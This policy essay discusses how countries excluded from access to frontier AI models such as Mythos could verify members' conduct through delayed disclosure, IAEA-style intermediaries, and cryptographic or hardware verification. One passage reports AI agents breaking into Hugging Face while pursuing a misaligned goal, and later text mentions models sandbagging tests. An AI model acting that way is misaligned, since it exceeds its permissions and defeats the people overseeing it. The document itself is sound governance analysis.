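Delay is pointless if attackers already have the capability. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a 17-year-old FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had presented as a discovery by Mythos. Keeping Mythos from the public therefore did little to hide flaws like that one.

But detecting a flaw is only part of an attack. When the internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own systems, the model could link several minor flaws into a working attack. Other frontier models found some of the same flaws but failed to turn them into usable attacks, according to Computing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly concluded from public evidence that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage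 in finding them was unclear.

The two abilities therefore needed different release schedules. Anthropic had good reason to wait some months before releasing the ability to write attacks. It had much less reason to delay warning that cheap, public models could already find serious flaws and advising every government to start scanning its software with them.

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

While the June directive was in force, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. On 17 June, as the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, announced that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited all countries to join (Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Chatham House warned that a scheme limited to certain countries would increase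 fears of a widening gap in capability and cybersecurity.

A list of trusted partners is a staged release only if the states not yet on it can see how and when they will gain access. Lutnick had also used the phrase "trusted partners" for the American organisations whose access he restored on 26 June, and it was unclear how the government had chosen them (Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

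Members could replace the word "trusted" with conditions that a state can meet. Manion suggested two for early warnings about flaws: confidence that a government will keep the embargo, and confidence that it will use the information only for defence. The European talks suggest a third, a secure place to run the model. Some governments still wouldn't meet these conditions, and members might reasonably never give them access. But a state that can't be trusted with the model may still run hospitals on the affected software, so when it gets warnings and patches shouldn't depend on when or whether it gets the model.

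### Testing delay against the three uses

A delay helps outsiders protect themselves only if the repair reaches them before the details do. The record so far is poor. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, and patches take time to write. Once a maintainer releases a patch, thousands of organisations still have to install it.

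Shortening the deadline to 30 days will put pressure on maintainers, but it won't give volunteers who look after a small project more time to work on it. If the deadline passes without a patch, attackers can learn from the publication about a flaw that most defenders can't repair. Members of an exclusive regime could do more for outsiders by paying for repairs and helping to install them than by changing the deadline.

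The release date matters much more for checking commitments. If members promise to publish their records "when it is safe", they can release the flattering ones early and find reasons to hold back the rest. Requiring them to publish every record after a year, whatever it contains, makes a missing record evidence against them.

Anthropic's dashboard shows how a holder can commit itself to a record before publishing it. It lists 7,349 hashes, which are short codes calculated from the full description of each flaw. When Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the company listed it. The company never removes an entry, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can also count the unpublished descriptions. Members could list hashes of their test results and incident reports in the same way.

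Delayed evidence is least useful for judging whether exclusion is still justified. If a model is seven months ahead of the trend, its advantage will probably be gone by the time evidence is published a year later. Members would therefore have to publish their main findings promptly and delay only the details, such as test tasks and transcripts.

### Automatic dates and discretion

Officials have to act to keep something secret if its release is automatic, but have to act to release it if the decision is left to their discretion. This matters because an official who releases something harmful may lose their career, while hardly anyone gets into trouble for keeping a harmless file closed. Suppose officials review a secret every three months and extend it 90% of the time. After two years and eight reviews, the chance that it is still secret is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With an automatic 90-day limit and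 at most two 90-day extensions, it would be public within 270 days.

A rigid deadline can also do harm. If Google had published the details of Meltdown and Spectre after 90 days, attackers would have had them while cloud companies were still working on repairs. The extension was probably right, but Google agreed to it after consulting the companies developing the repairs, and nobody in those talks represented the governments and smaller companies that didn't know about the flaws.

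A sensible rule would set a default release date and allow limited extensions, approved by someone other than the holder of the information. Anthropic's policy on reporting software flaws partly meets this standard. It sets default dates and requires the company to explain any change, but the company can depart from them for a "compelling security-related reason" or in "extenuating circumstances", and it decides for itself what qualifies. That discretion is tolerable for a company reporting flaws in other people's software, but a government withholding evidence about its own conduct should have less of it.

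A company's release timetable also can't bind its government. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 pm Washington time and had to comply at once, regardless of what it had offered ENISA. Excluded states would need the release dates written into an agreement between governments that requires notice and reasons for any suspension.

### Whether late information is worthless

One might object that AI moves so fast that information delayed by a year is useless. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, had a successor by June and was offering Mythos 5.1 by October. A government that received the April test results in 2027 would be preparing for a model that nobody at the frontier still used.

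This objection is largely right about self-protection, and members should send warnings within days. But if rivals will have an equivalent model in six to 12 months, as Anthropic predicted, members can't argue that their own model's capabilities must stay secret for five years.

Information released late is also still good evidence of how members behaved. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for defense, but according to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A full record of 2026, even if published in 2027, could show whether the NSA kept flaws for its own attacks instead of reporting them. It could also show whether the fear of a China-linked group was well founded, and on what day officials could have warned other countries.

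An excluded state could use that record to decide whether to believe the members' next assurance. The prospect of publication might also restrain officials when they make decisions, if publication would come soon enough to affect them. Under a ten-year rule, most of those responsible would have left office before anyone could ask them about their decisions.

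## Passing information through an intermediary

An intermediary is a body that sees sensitive information and passes on only its conclusions. Suppose a member of an exclusive regime has promised to test every new model before using it, and an excluded state wants to know whether it did. Officials of the intermediary read the test records in the member's offices, compare them with a list of the models the member has trained, and question the staff. They report that the member tested eleven of its twelve models. The excluded state learns about the missing test, but the details of how the tests work stay confidential.

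Outsiders who rely on an intermediary never get the document to check for themselves, as they eventually would after a delayed release, so they have to decide whether to trust the intermediary's judgement. In return, they get the work of specialists, which many of them need. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Their governments could do little with raw test records.

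### Why secrecy can make states more open

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that some international organisations help states cooperate by keeping secrets. Scholars usually credit international organisations with spreading information.

A state benefits from proving a violation, for example by getting a rival punished or clearing its own name. Carnegie and Carson call this the incrimination benefit. But publishing the proof may let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the state, which is the adaptation cost. After Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, for example, Serbian leaders destroyed the mass graves. A state facing both the benefit and the cost has a "disclosure dilemma" and typically stays silent. Leaving out the sensitive details doesn't solve the problem, because states have reasons to lie and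 an accusation without those details is hard to believe.

An organisation can ease the dilemma by receiving the full evidence, keeping it secure, having its own experts vet it, and publishing only their conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted procedures to protect confidential evidence. The United States, which had argued with the tribunal for years over classified material, then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson find some kind of confidentiality process in almost half of international organisations.

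Their argument can be put as a simple inequality. A state shares its evidence when

B > p × C

where B is the incrimination benefit, C is the adaptation cost if everyone learns the details, and p is the chance that they will. If B is $10 million and C is $100 million, the state won't publish, because p is then 1. If it can give the evidence to an organisation with a 5% chance of leaking, the expected cost falls to $5 million and sharing becomes worthwhile.

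### The evidence from nuclear intelligence

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They gathered new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases rather than a few famous ones. According to the summary published with Carnegie's replication data, as the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

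The finding about sharing is the more convincing of the two. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2012) recounts that the IAEA began to rely more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from inspectors. It is hard to know how much of the fall in suspected facilities came from confidentiality, because the Cold War ended in the same years, inspectors later gained wider powers, and proliferators may have become better at hiding.

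### When a powerful state reports on itself

The nuclear study covers states informing on others, whereas excluded states mostly want information that members have about themselves. The theory also applies to this case. In a draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson note that the state with the information can also be the suspected violator. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the information that could have helped clear it. A trusted organisation could have examined that information in private.

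But this helps only with a member that has a good record. If a member's files would reveal that it broke its promises, B is negative, and the member will withhold them even if p is zero. A confidential channel therefore yields mostly favourable information. Carnegie and Carson see a related problem even when states inform on others, since a government can share or withhold secrets to steer the organisation's attention.

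The channel is still useful because a member that refuses to let even a secure intermediary see its files can't easily blame the risk of proliferation. Excluded states may then infer that the member is hiding something, like Buchanan and Keohane's used-car buyer, whose seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. This inference is weaker if the intermediary is less secure, since a member could reasonably refuse to show its training methods to a body that leaks.

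To learn bad news, the intermediary needs a legal right to specified records, and it needs evidence from sources other than the member. The original theory applies well to that evidence. An excluded state that traces a break-in at a hospital to a member's model may not want to publish the hospital's logs, because they would show other attackers the hospital's weaknesses. It could instead give the logs to an intermediary in confidence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, similarly concludes that sharing intelligence with verification bodies is risky for both sides but critical to arms control.

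### How the IAEA handles what it knows

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and any other confidential information it learns. The agency may give specific findings to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them for their work, but generally to nobody else. A state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. An intermediary for AI could apply the same rule to test transcripts and training records.

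The board has 35 member states, most of them without nuclear weapons. It receives a confidential annual report on safeguards and restricted reports on countries of concern, such as Iran. Journalists often obtain the reports on Iran within hours. The public gets a short annual statement of the agency's conclusions, including the countries where it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Outsiders cannot read the inspection records behind those conclusions.

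The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best working example of an intermediary, but most of the information flows in the wrong direction for excluded states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states that renounced nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections voluntarily, choose which civil sites to offer, and exclude their weapons programmes. The IAEA therefore mainly informs powerful states, and everyone else, about the states without nuclear weapons. An AI intermediary serving excluded states would have to inspect powerful states, and the IAEA's record doesn't show that they would allow it.

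### Who read Libya's bomb designs

In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its secret weapons programmes. It had bought uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had also supplied documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had to find out what the documents were and whether Libya had used them. But Libya and most of the agency's other member states had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the documents held the kind of knowledge the treaty was meant to keep from spreading.

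The agency's solution was to let only a few specialists from nuclear-weapon states examine the documents. These specialists had weapons experience and would learn little that their own governments didn't already know. In January 2004 the documents went to the United States under IAEA seal. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was from Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, but he still ran the wider investigation and reported its results.

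In February ElBaradei reported to the board that Libya had received weapon design documents from a foreign source, and that Libya said it had done nothing with them. In March the board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but praised it for coming forward. Board members without nuclear weapons had to make that decision without seeing the designs, which they could do because it depended on whether Libya had the documents and what it had done with them, not on whether the bomb would work.

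An AI intermediary could divide its work in the same way. Staff from member states would read the few records that could spread a capability, such as a training recipe. Staff from excluded states could check the list of models, the dates of the tests and who approved each release, and could choose at random which records their colleagues open. They would still depend on those colleagues to read the most sensitive records, unless a technical device such as an information barrier could check some of them instead.

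### Candidates for the job in AI

Three existing bodies give governments shared assessments of advanced AI. The table compares them with the IAEA.

| Body | Does it see non-public information? | Do states likely to be excluded take part? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | It has no right to any, and its mandate is to analyse existing research | Yes, through experts from all five UN regions |
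| *International AI Safety Report* | It is a synthesis of published literature | Yes, through an advisory panel from 30 countries |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Some of its members do, under their own arrangements with developers | A few, such as Kenya |
| IAEA, for comparison | Yes, under its agreements with states | Yes, states without nuclear weapons hold most seats on its board |

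The UN panel is the most open to excluded states. It includes experts from Burkina Faso, Pakistan, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, alongside two each from the United States and China. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so it can't examine the uses of AI that excluded states may fear most. In its preliminary report, the panel concedes that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

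The panel can still be useful without secrets. In September it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel wrote that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The brief gave every government an independent opinion on what the incident meant, two months after OpenAI's own account. But the panel has no power to demand OpenAI's internal logs, and governments that wanted to know whether the company had left anything out would need a body with that power.

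The *International AI Safety Report* has much the same strengths and limits. About 100 experts wrote the 2025 edition, which names as advisers the UN, the European Union, the OECD and 30 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed that a broad UN process coexist with a faster, more technical annual report led by independent scientists, because a purely technical process inside the UN might dilute its findings about risks. However, an excluded state should be careful about treating the safety report and the UN panel as independent sources, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the safety report on how developers control test data.

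The evaluation network is the intermediary closest to the secret information. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and Kenya was the only African country. Institutes such as Britain's AISI test some models before release and see material that the public doesn't. But the network itself has no right to that material, and one institute can pass it to another only if its arrangement with the developer allows it. The UN panel describes the network and similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

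The bodies most open to excluded states therefore have no access to secrets, while the institutes that do have access belong mainly to states likely to be members. Excluded states could ask for seats in the network, or for the UN panel to have a right of access. Seats are probably easier to get, because the institutes already have secure ways of working with developers, but these seats would be of little use if the institutes kept discussing the important results in pairs.

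### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A body that did all this would be the kind of intermediary excluded states need.

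So far it is only a request, and a successor will have to pursue it because Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The summit's Call to Action is mainly about funding AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. The UN panel took a similar line the day before, in a brief described in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), which advised that countries can adapt openly available models or build smaller systems for particular tasks. This is sensible advice for a health ministry, but it wouldn't help an excluded government find out what the members' strongest models can do to its power grid.

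### Middle powers as brokers

Some states might be better intermediaries than a committee. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons not to try very hard. Tran argues that trust therefore depends on certificates, audits and other procedures. When the great powers can't verify each other's claims, a capable state with ties to both can gain influence by certifying, mediating and translating between their rules.

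Singapore fits the role best of Tran's three cases. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate issues without joining any one camp, and it offers certification schemes and independent audits that don't require companies to reveal how their models work. South Korea's leverage comes from making more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and it has used delay and diplomacy to avoid choosing between its American ally and its Chinese customers. India's strength is shaping the debate, as when it used the 2023 G20 summit to turn attention towards development and inclusion.

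These cases show that middle powers can influence rules, but none involves a broker inspecting a secret model and vouching for it to a state that could not see it. An audit of procedures is also weaker evidence than it may look, because an auditor can truthfully certify that a company followed its testing process without knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Tran calls the work an initial exploration that does not offer a full causal theory.

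A broker can also come under pressure. South Korean firms needed American waivers to keep sending chip-making equipment to their factories in China, and in 2025 Washington signalled that it might revoke them. A government in that position would find it hard to announce that the United States had broken an AI commitment. South Korea might not even count as an outsider, because Belfield's agreement would rely on the control that it and other countries have over the chip supply chain. Singapore depends less on any single partner, but it also hosts data centres for American cloud companies.

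A panel of several brokers would be harder to pressure than a single broker. Member states might nominate one state, excluded states might nominate another, and those two might choose a third, much as parties to a commercial dispute choose arbitrators. The panel would need its own technical staff and the right to publish a finding even if one broker objected.

### Where an intermediary can fail

An intermediary that sees only what members hand over can honestly reach a wrong conclusion. Before 1991 the IAEA mostly inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, and it missed the programme next to them. An AI intermediary should therefore compare a member's records with evidence the member doesn't control. If satellite estimates of the member's computing power suggest twice as much training as the records show, the inspectors know that something is missing from the records. They should also state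 in each report what they asked for and did not get.

Carnegie and Carson find that bodies such as the IAEA and the World Trade Organization often protect sensitive information surprisingly well, because they limit access to small groups and reward discretion. But an intermediary can also suffer when somebody else leaks information. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that it said came from Iran's nuclear weapons research. Officials of a country critical of Iran had supplied it. Physicists soon found a basic error in the graph, which raised doubts about the IAEA's wider evidence even though the agency had not released the graph. The Carnegie Endowment warned at the time that the agency's credibility would suffer if it did not vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully.

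Capture is harder to detect than a leak. It happens when those a body is supposed to check gain influence over it through money, staff or friendship. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. Such ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding. But readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the body by its independence, so an intermediary should disclose its funders and its members' interests before it publishes any conclusions.

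An intermediary may also keep quiet with good intentions. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken an international order by revealing how common cheating is and making the cheaters look more threatening to other states. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. Officials of an AI intermediary might similarly conceal a member's secret training run for fear of starting a race. That fear could be reasonable where a major rival would hear the finding, but if officials can withhold findings whenever they like, states can't rely much on a clean report. The regime could let officials delay a finding for a fixed period but not suppress it.

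Staffing affects all of these risks. Like a redactor, an intermediary would have to draw most of its experts from AI companies and member governments, and many would want to return to those jobs. The IAEA's agreements let a state reject a proposed inspector, and a member of an AI regime with the same right could make the problem worse by turning away every inspector from an excluded state. The regime could limit how many inspectors a member can refuse, and require the intermediary to replace a rejected inspector with another from the same group of states.

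### Why an excluded state might believe the answer

A favourable conclusion is worth believing only if the intermediary would probably have reached a different one had the facts been bad. Suppose an excluded state thinks there is a 70% chance that a member kept its commitments. A good intermediary clears 95% of members that kept theirs and wrongly clears 20% of those that didn't. If it clears this one, the state should raise its estimate to 92%:

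0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

A captured intermediary also clears 95% of honest members, but it clears 90% of cheats, so its approval raises the estimate only from 70% to 71%. An excluded state should therefore give more weight to whether the intermediary has ever published something a powerful member disliked than to how many experts signed a report.

The IAEA passed that test in 2003. The United States had given it documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency vetted the documents and concluded that they were not authentic. ElBaradei said so publicly to the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the American-led invasion of Iraq, when the United States badly wanted the opposite answer.

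A new AI intermediary would have no such track record, but it could build one by giving answers that outsiders can check later. If members have to publish their records after a year, excluded states can compare them with what the intermediary reported at the time. Excluded states could never check its reports on records too dangerous to release, but they would have some reason to trust those reports if it had described the other records accurately, including the embarrassing ones.

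## Proving a claim without revealing the secret behind it

If a record is too dangerous ever to release, a technical proof could mean that outsiders don't have to rely wholly on an intermediary's word. Nuclear weapons inspectors have looked for such proofs for decades, because they need to confirm that a warhead is real but must not learn how to build one.

### Norway and Britain practise on a pretend bomb

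In 2007 Britain and Norway began to work out how a state without nuclear weapons, like Norway, could watch a nuclear-armed state, like Britain, dismantle a warhead. No such pair of states had tried this before, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Britain from sharing its weapon designs with Norway.

The two governments invented two countries for their exercises. Torland had ten Odin nuclear bombs and invited inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantling of one. Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, reversing their countries' real status. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium.

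Luvania's inspectors first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate the rules. They returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through several days of dismantling. Torland controlled what they saw through managed access, a set of agreed procedures for letting people without security clearance into a secret site. Guards checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. Escorts kept them out of marked zones, and covers hid sensitive equipment. Torland gave the inspectors numbered pads for their notes and read the notes before they left the area.

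Managed access protects the host's secrets, but it doesn't tell inspectors what is inside a closed container. For that, the two countries designed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. Theirs worked in four steps:

1. A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container. These energies identify the radioactive material, but they could also give away secrets about the weapon.
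2. A computer in a closed box compares them with the energies expected from the material that the host declared.
3. A green light comes on if enough of the declared material is there, and a red light if it isn't.
4. The box deletes the measurements.

A rigged box could show green for anything, so both sides had to trust its design. British and Norwegian engineers therefore designed it together from ordinary commercial parts, and each country built one prototype. Inspectors could ask the host to swap a part just before a test and then examine the part that was removed.

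The inspectors also had to make sure nobody moved the material between measurements. They swept the rooms with radiation monitors and put seals on containers, walls and doors. Each seal had glitter set in glue, which formed a random pattern that the host could not copy, and the inspectors compared photographs of the pattern over time.

The barrier gave the correct result all four times the inspectors used it. Luvania's team was highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and Torland's team was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets. The teams also found practical weaknesses. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

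The British were much stricter hosts when Norwegian inspectors visited a mock facility at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, an exercise described in the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*. They refused to provide maps and limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. Changing into protective clothing used up much of that time, because the two sides had not agreed whether the 75 minutes started at the door of the building or of the inner room. The planners concluded that a cooperative host makes inspectors more confident, which is a problem for any regime that expects its members to cooperate only reluctantly.

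States that distrust the host's equipment could use a method from that visit. The hosts offered a batch of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. The inspectors took one set away and destroyed it to look for tampering, while the hosts used the other. A host that had tampered with the seals could not have known which ones the inspectors would take apart.

### What the exercises left open

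The inspectors never established that the object was an Odin bomb. The green light showed only that the container held the declared material, so a lump of that material without a bomb would also have passed. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. They asked for documents about the bomb's history to address it, but documents have limited value unless measurements support them.

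Russia objects to any role for states without nuclear weapons in verifying disarmament. Its diplomats have argued that verification is a matter for the parties to each treaty, and that involving other states risks spreading sensitive knowledge. The exercises are some evidence against the second argument, although nobody inspected a real warhead. They can't settle the first, which is about who is entitled to check. Members of an exclusive AI regime could also argue that only they are entitled to check, and a better verification device would not resolve that dispute.

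### A measurement that hides its own result

An information barrier records the secret and then deletes it, so the host has to trust the deletion. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a test that never records the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

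The test compares a warhead with another that the inspectors already accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each one and hits a grid of detectors on the far side. Normally the counts would form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly sets each detector to a starting count, chosen so that the preset count and the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead add up to the same total at every detector.

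Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and 300 neutrons get through a genuine warhead at one spot. The host loads the detector at that spot with 700. If the warhead under test is genuine, that detector ends near 1,000, as does every other detector, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at that spot, the detector ends near 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is only about 32, so the inspectors can detect the fake.

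The host must also vary the loads at random. If the host loaded exactly 700 into the detector every time, only the count of about 300 neutrons would vary, by about 17, and inspectors who repeated the test could work out the secret number from the size of that variation.

A dishonest host might load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which one goes behind the accepted warhead. A set adjusted for the fake has an even chance of being placed there, and the resulting picture would not be blank. If the host cheats in five separate rounds, the inspectors catch it with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

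A Princeton team later demonstrated the method on small arrangements of metal cubes. The method still needs one warhead that everyone accepts as real, which inspectors might get by taking one from a randomly chosen missile on active duty. It hides the design only if the host is honest, because a fake warhead produces a picture of how it differs from the real one.

### Commitments and random checks

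In AI, the secret is usually a computer file, which is easier to work with than a bomb. The owner can commit to a file by publishing its hash, the kind of short code that Anthropic lists for its undisclosed software flaws. Nobody can reconstruct a long file from its hash, but people may be able to guess a short one. If a developer published the hash of a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

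A member could use commitments to prove what its chips did. During a training run, it saves the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between, and sends outsiders only the hashes. After the run, the outsiders pick some segments at random. The member loads those segments into a sealed facility, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the training from the start of each segment, and reports whether it gets the saved result. The member has already committed to every segment, so it can't correct only the ones the outsiders choose.

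If a fraction f of the segments is false and outsiders check k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This holds whether the log has a hundred thousand segments or a hundred million, so very large runs don't need more checks. Smaller frauds do, because if only 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks catch one just 26% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would catch a fraud of that size with about 96% confidence.

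A tiny fraction of a large site's work can break a limit. Colossus 2 could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a month, and the draft superintelligence treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴. A forbidden run could take up as little as 1/1,500 of the site's work that month, and might be logged as answers to customers. To have a 95% chance of catching it, outsiders would have to check about 4,500 randomly chosen segments of the work. If each segment covers one second of the whole site's work, they would have to repeat 75 minutes of it, or 0.17% of the month. A sealed facility with 3,000 H100 chips could do that in about 26 days.

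Honest operators will fail some checks too. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, and stray radiation occasionally flips a bit. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to match, 4,500 checks a month would produce four or five false alarms. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, disclosing more at each stage. A member that faced frequent false alarms would gradually reveal much of what the system was meant to protect.

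Random checks also can't catch work that the owner left out of the log. To address this, Cankaya and Kryś's group proposes a device at the point where data enters and leaves the site. It copies and hashes all traffic, so the owner can't secretly send out the results of an unlogged run. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the outsiders, so the owner can confirm that it sends only hashes and neither side has to trust the other's processors.

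The group has not yet built the device, and by its own estimates the design has a serious leak. An operator could hide data in the small random variations of a model's answers. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle out 40 megabits a second from a site with 200,000 chips, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

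### Proving a test score

An excluded state that wants to know whether a model is dangerous would learn more from a test score than from a training log. Suppose its experts have written a test of whether a model can attack power grids. They want to keep the questions secret, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model, and the experts publish a hash of their questions.
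2. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and mark the answers.
3. They load the model and the questions into a sealed computer, which checks both hashes.
4. The computer runs the test, releases the score or just a pass or fail, and erases everything else.

Parts of this approach already work. According to Lawfare, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, ran a demonstration with Britain's AISI and Anthropic in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on data each kept private.

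The sealed computer could rely on confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that keeps data encrypted during use and produces a signed statement of which program ran. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists the feature's weaknesses. Users have to trust the chip's maker and its handling of the encryption keys. The feature gives little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and it doesn't yet suit the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory.

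A zero-knowledge proof would let governments rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The developer would publish a certificate that the model it had committed to gave the stated answers, and any government could check it without visiting a data centre. However, producing such a certificate has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the time from minutes to milliseconds by committing to every step of a model's calculation and opening only a few random ones, but their method gives statistical confidence rather than a full proof.

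Proving that a model was trained as claimed is harder than proving that it produced a single answer. Earlier systems covered only running a model or lightly retraining it, and handled models of up to about 13 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a proof for full-scale training is within reach.

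A proof shows only that the score was calculated correctly. The questions may still be poor, or the model may have been sandbagging. The initialization problem also remains, because a hash shows that the sealed computer tested the file the developer committed to, which may not be the developer's most dangerous model or the one it actually uses. Developers could fix part of this by signing each answer their models give in a way that ties it to a particular model, and Anthropic has promised a prototype. Outsiders could then tell whether the model answering the public is the one that passed the test, but not whether the developer is keeping a stronger one to itself.

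### What was feasible in 2025

Two reports from July 2025 assess how much of this states could use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The report covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months.

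Baker and colleagues think the three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, because they need little new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could already verify a scheme to pool resources, but not rules on what data centres compute. They expect verification of such rules to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That effort would include building and guarding a neutral data centre together, where the parties can run checks on each other's secrets.

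| Method | How soon it could be ready | Difficulty for an excluded state |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now, with unknown reliability | Members control access to the staff |
| Confidential computing | Soon, on chips that already have it | It must trust a chip maker in a member state |
| Network taps and other devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months for the devices, a few years for a full system | It needs a device of its own that it can trust |
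| New features inside chips | Several years | It has no say in the design |

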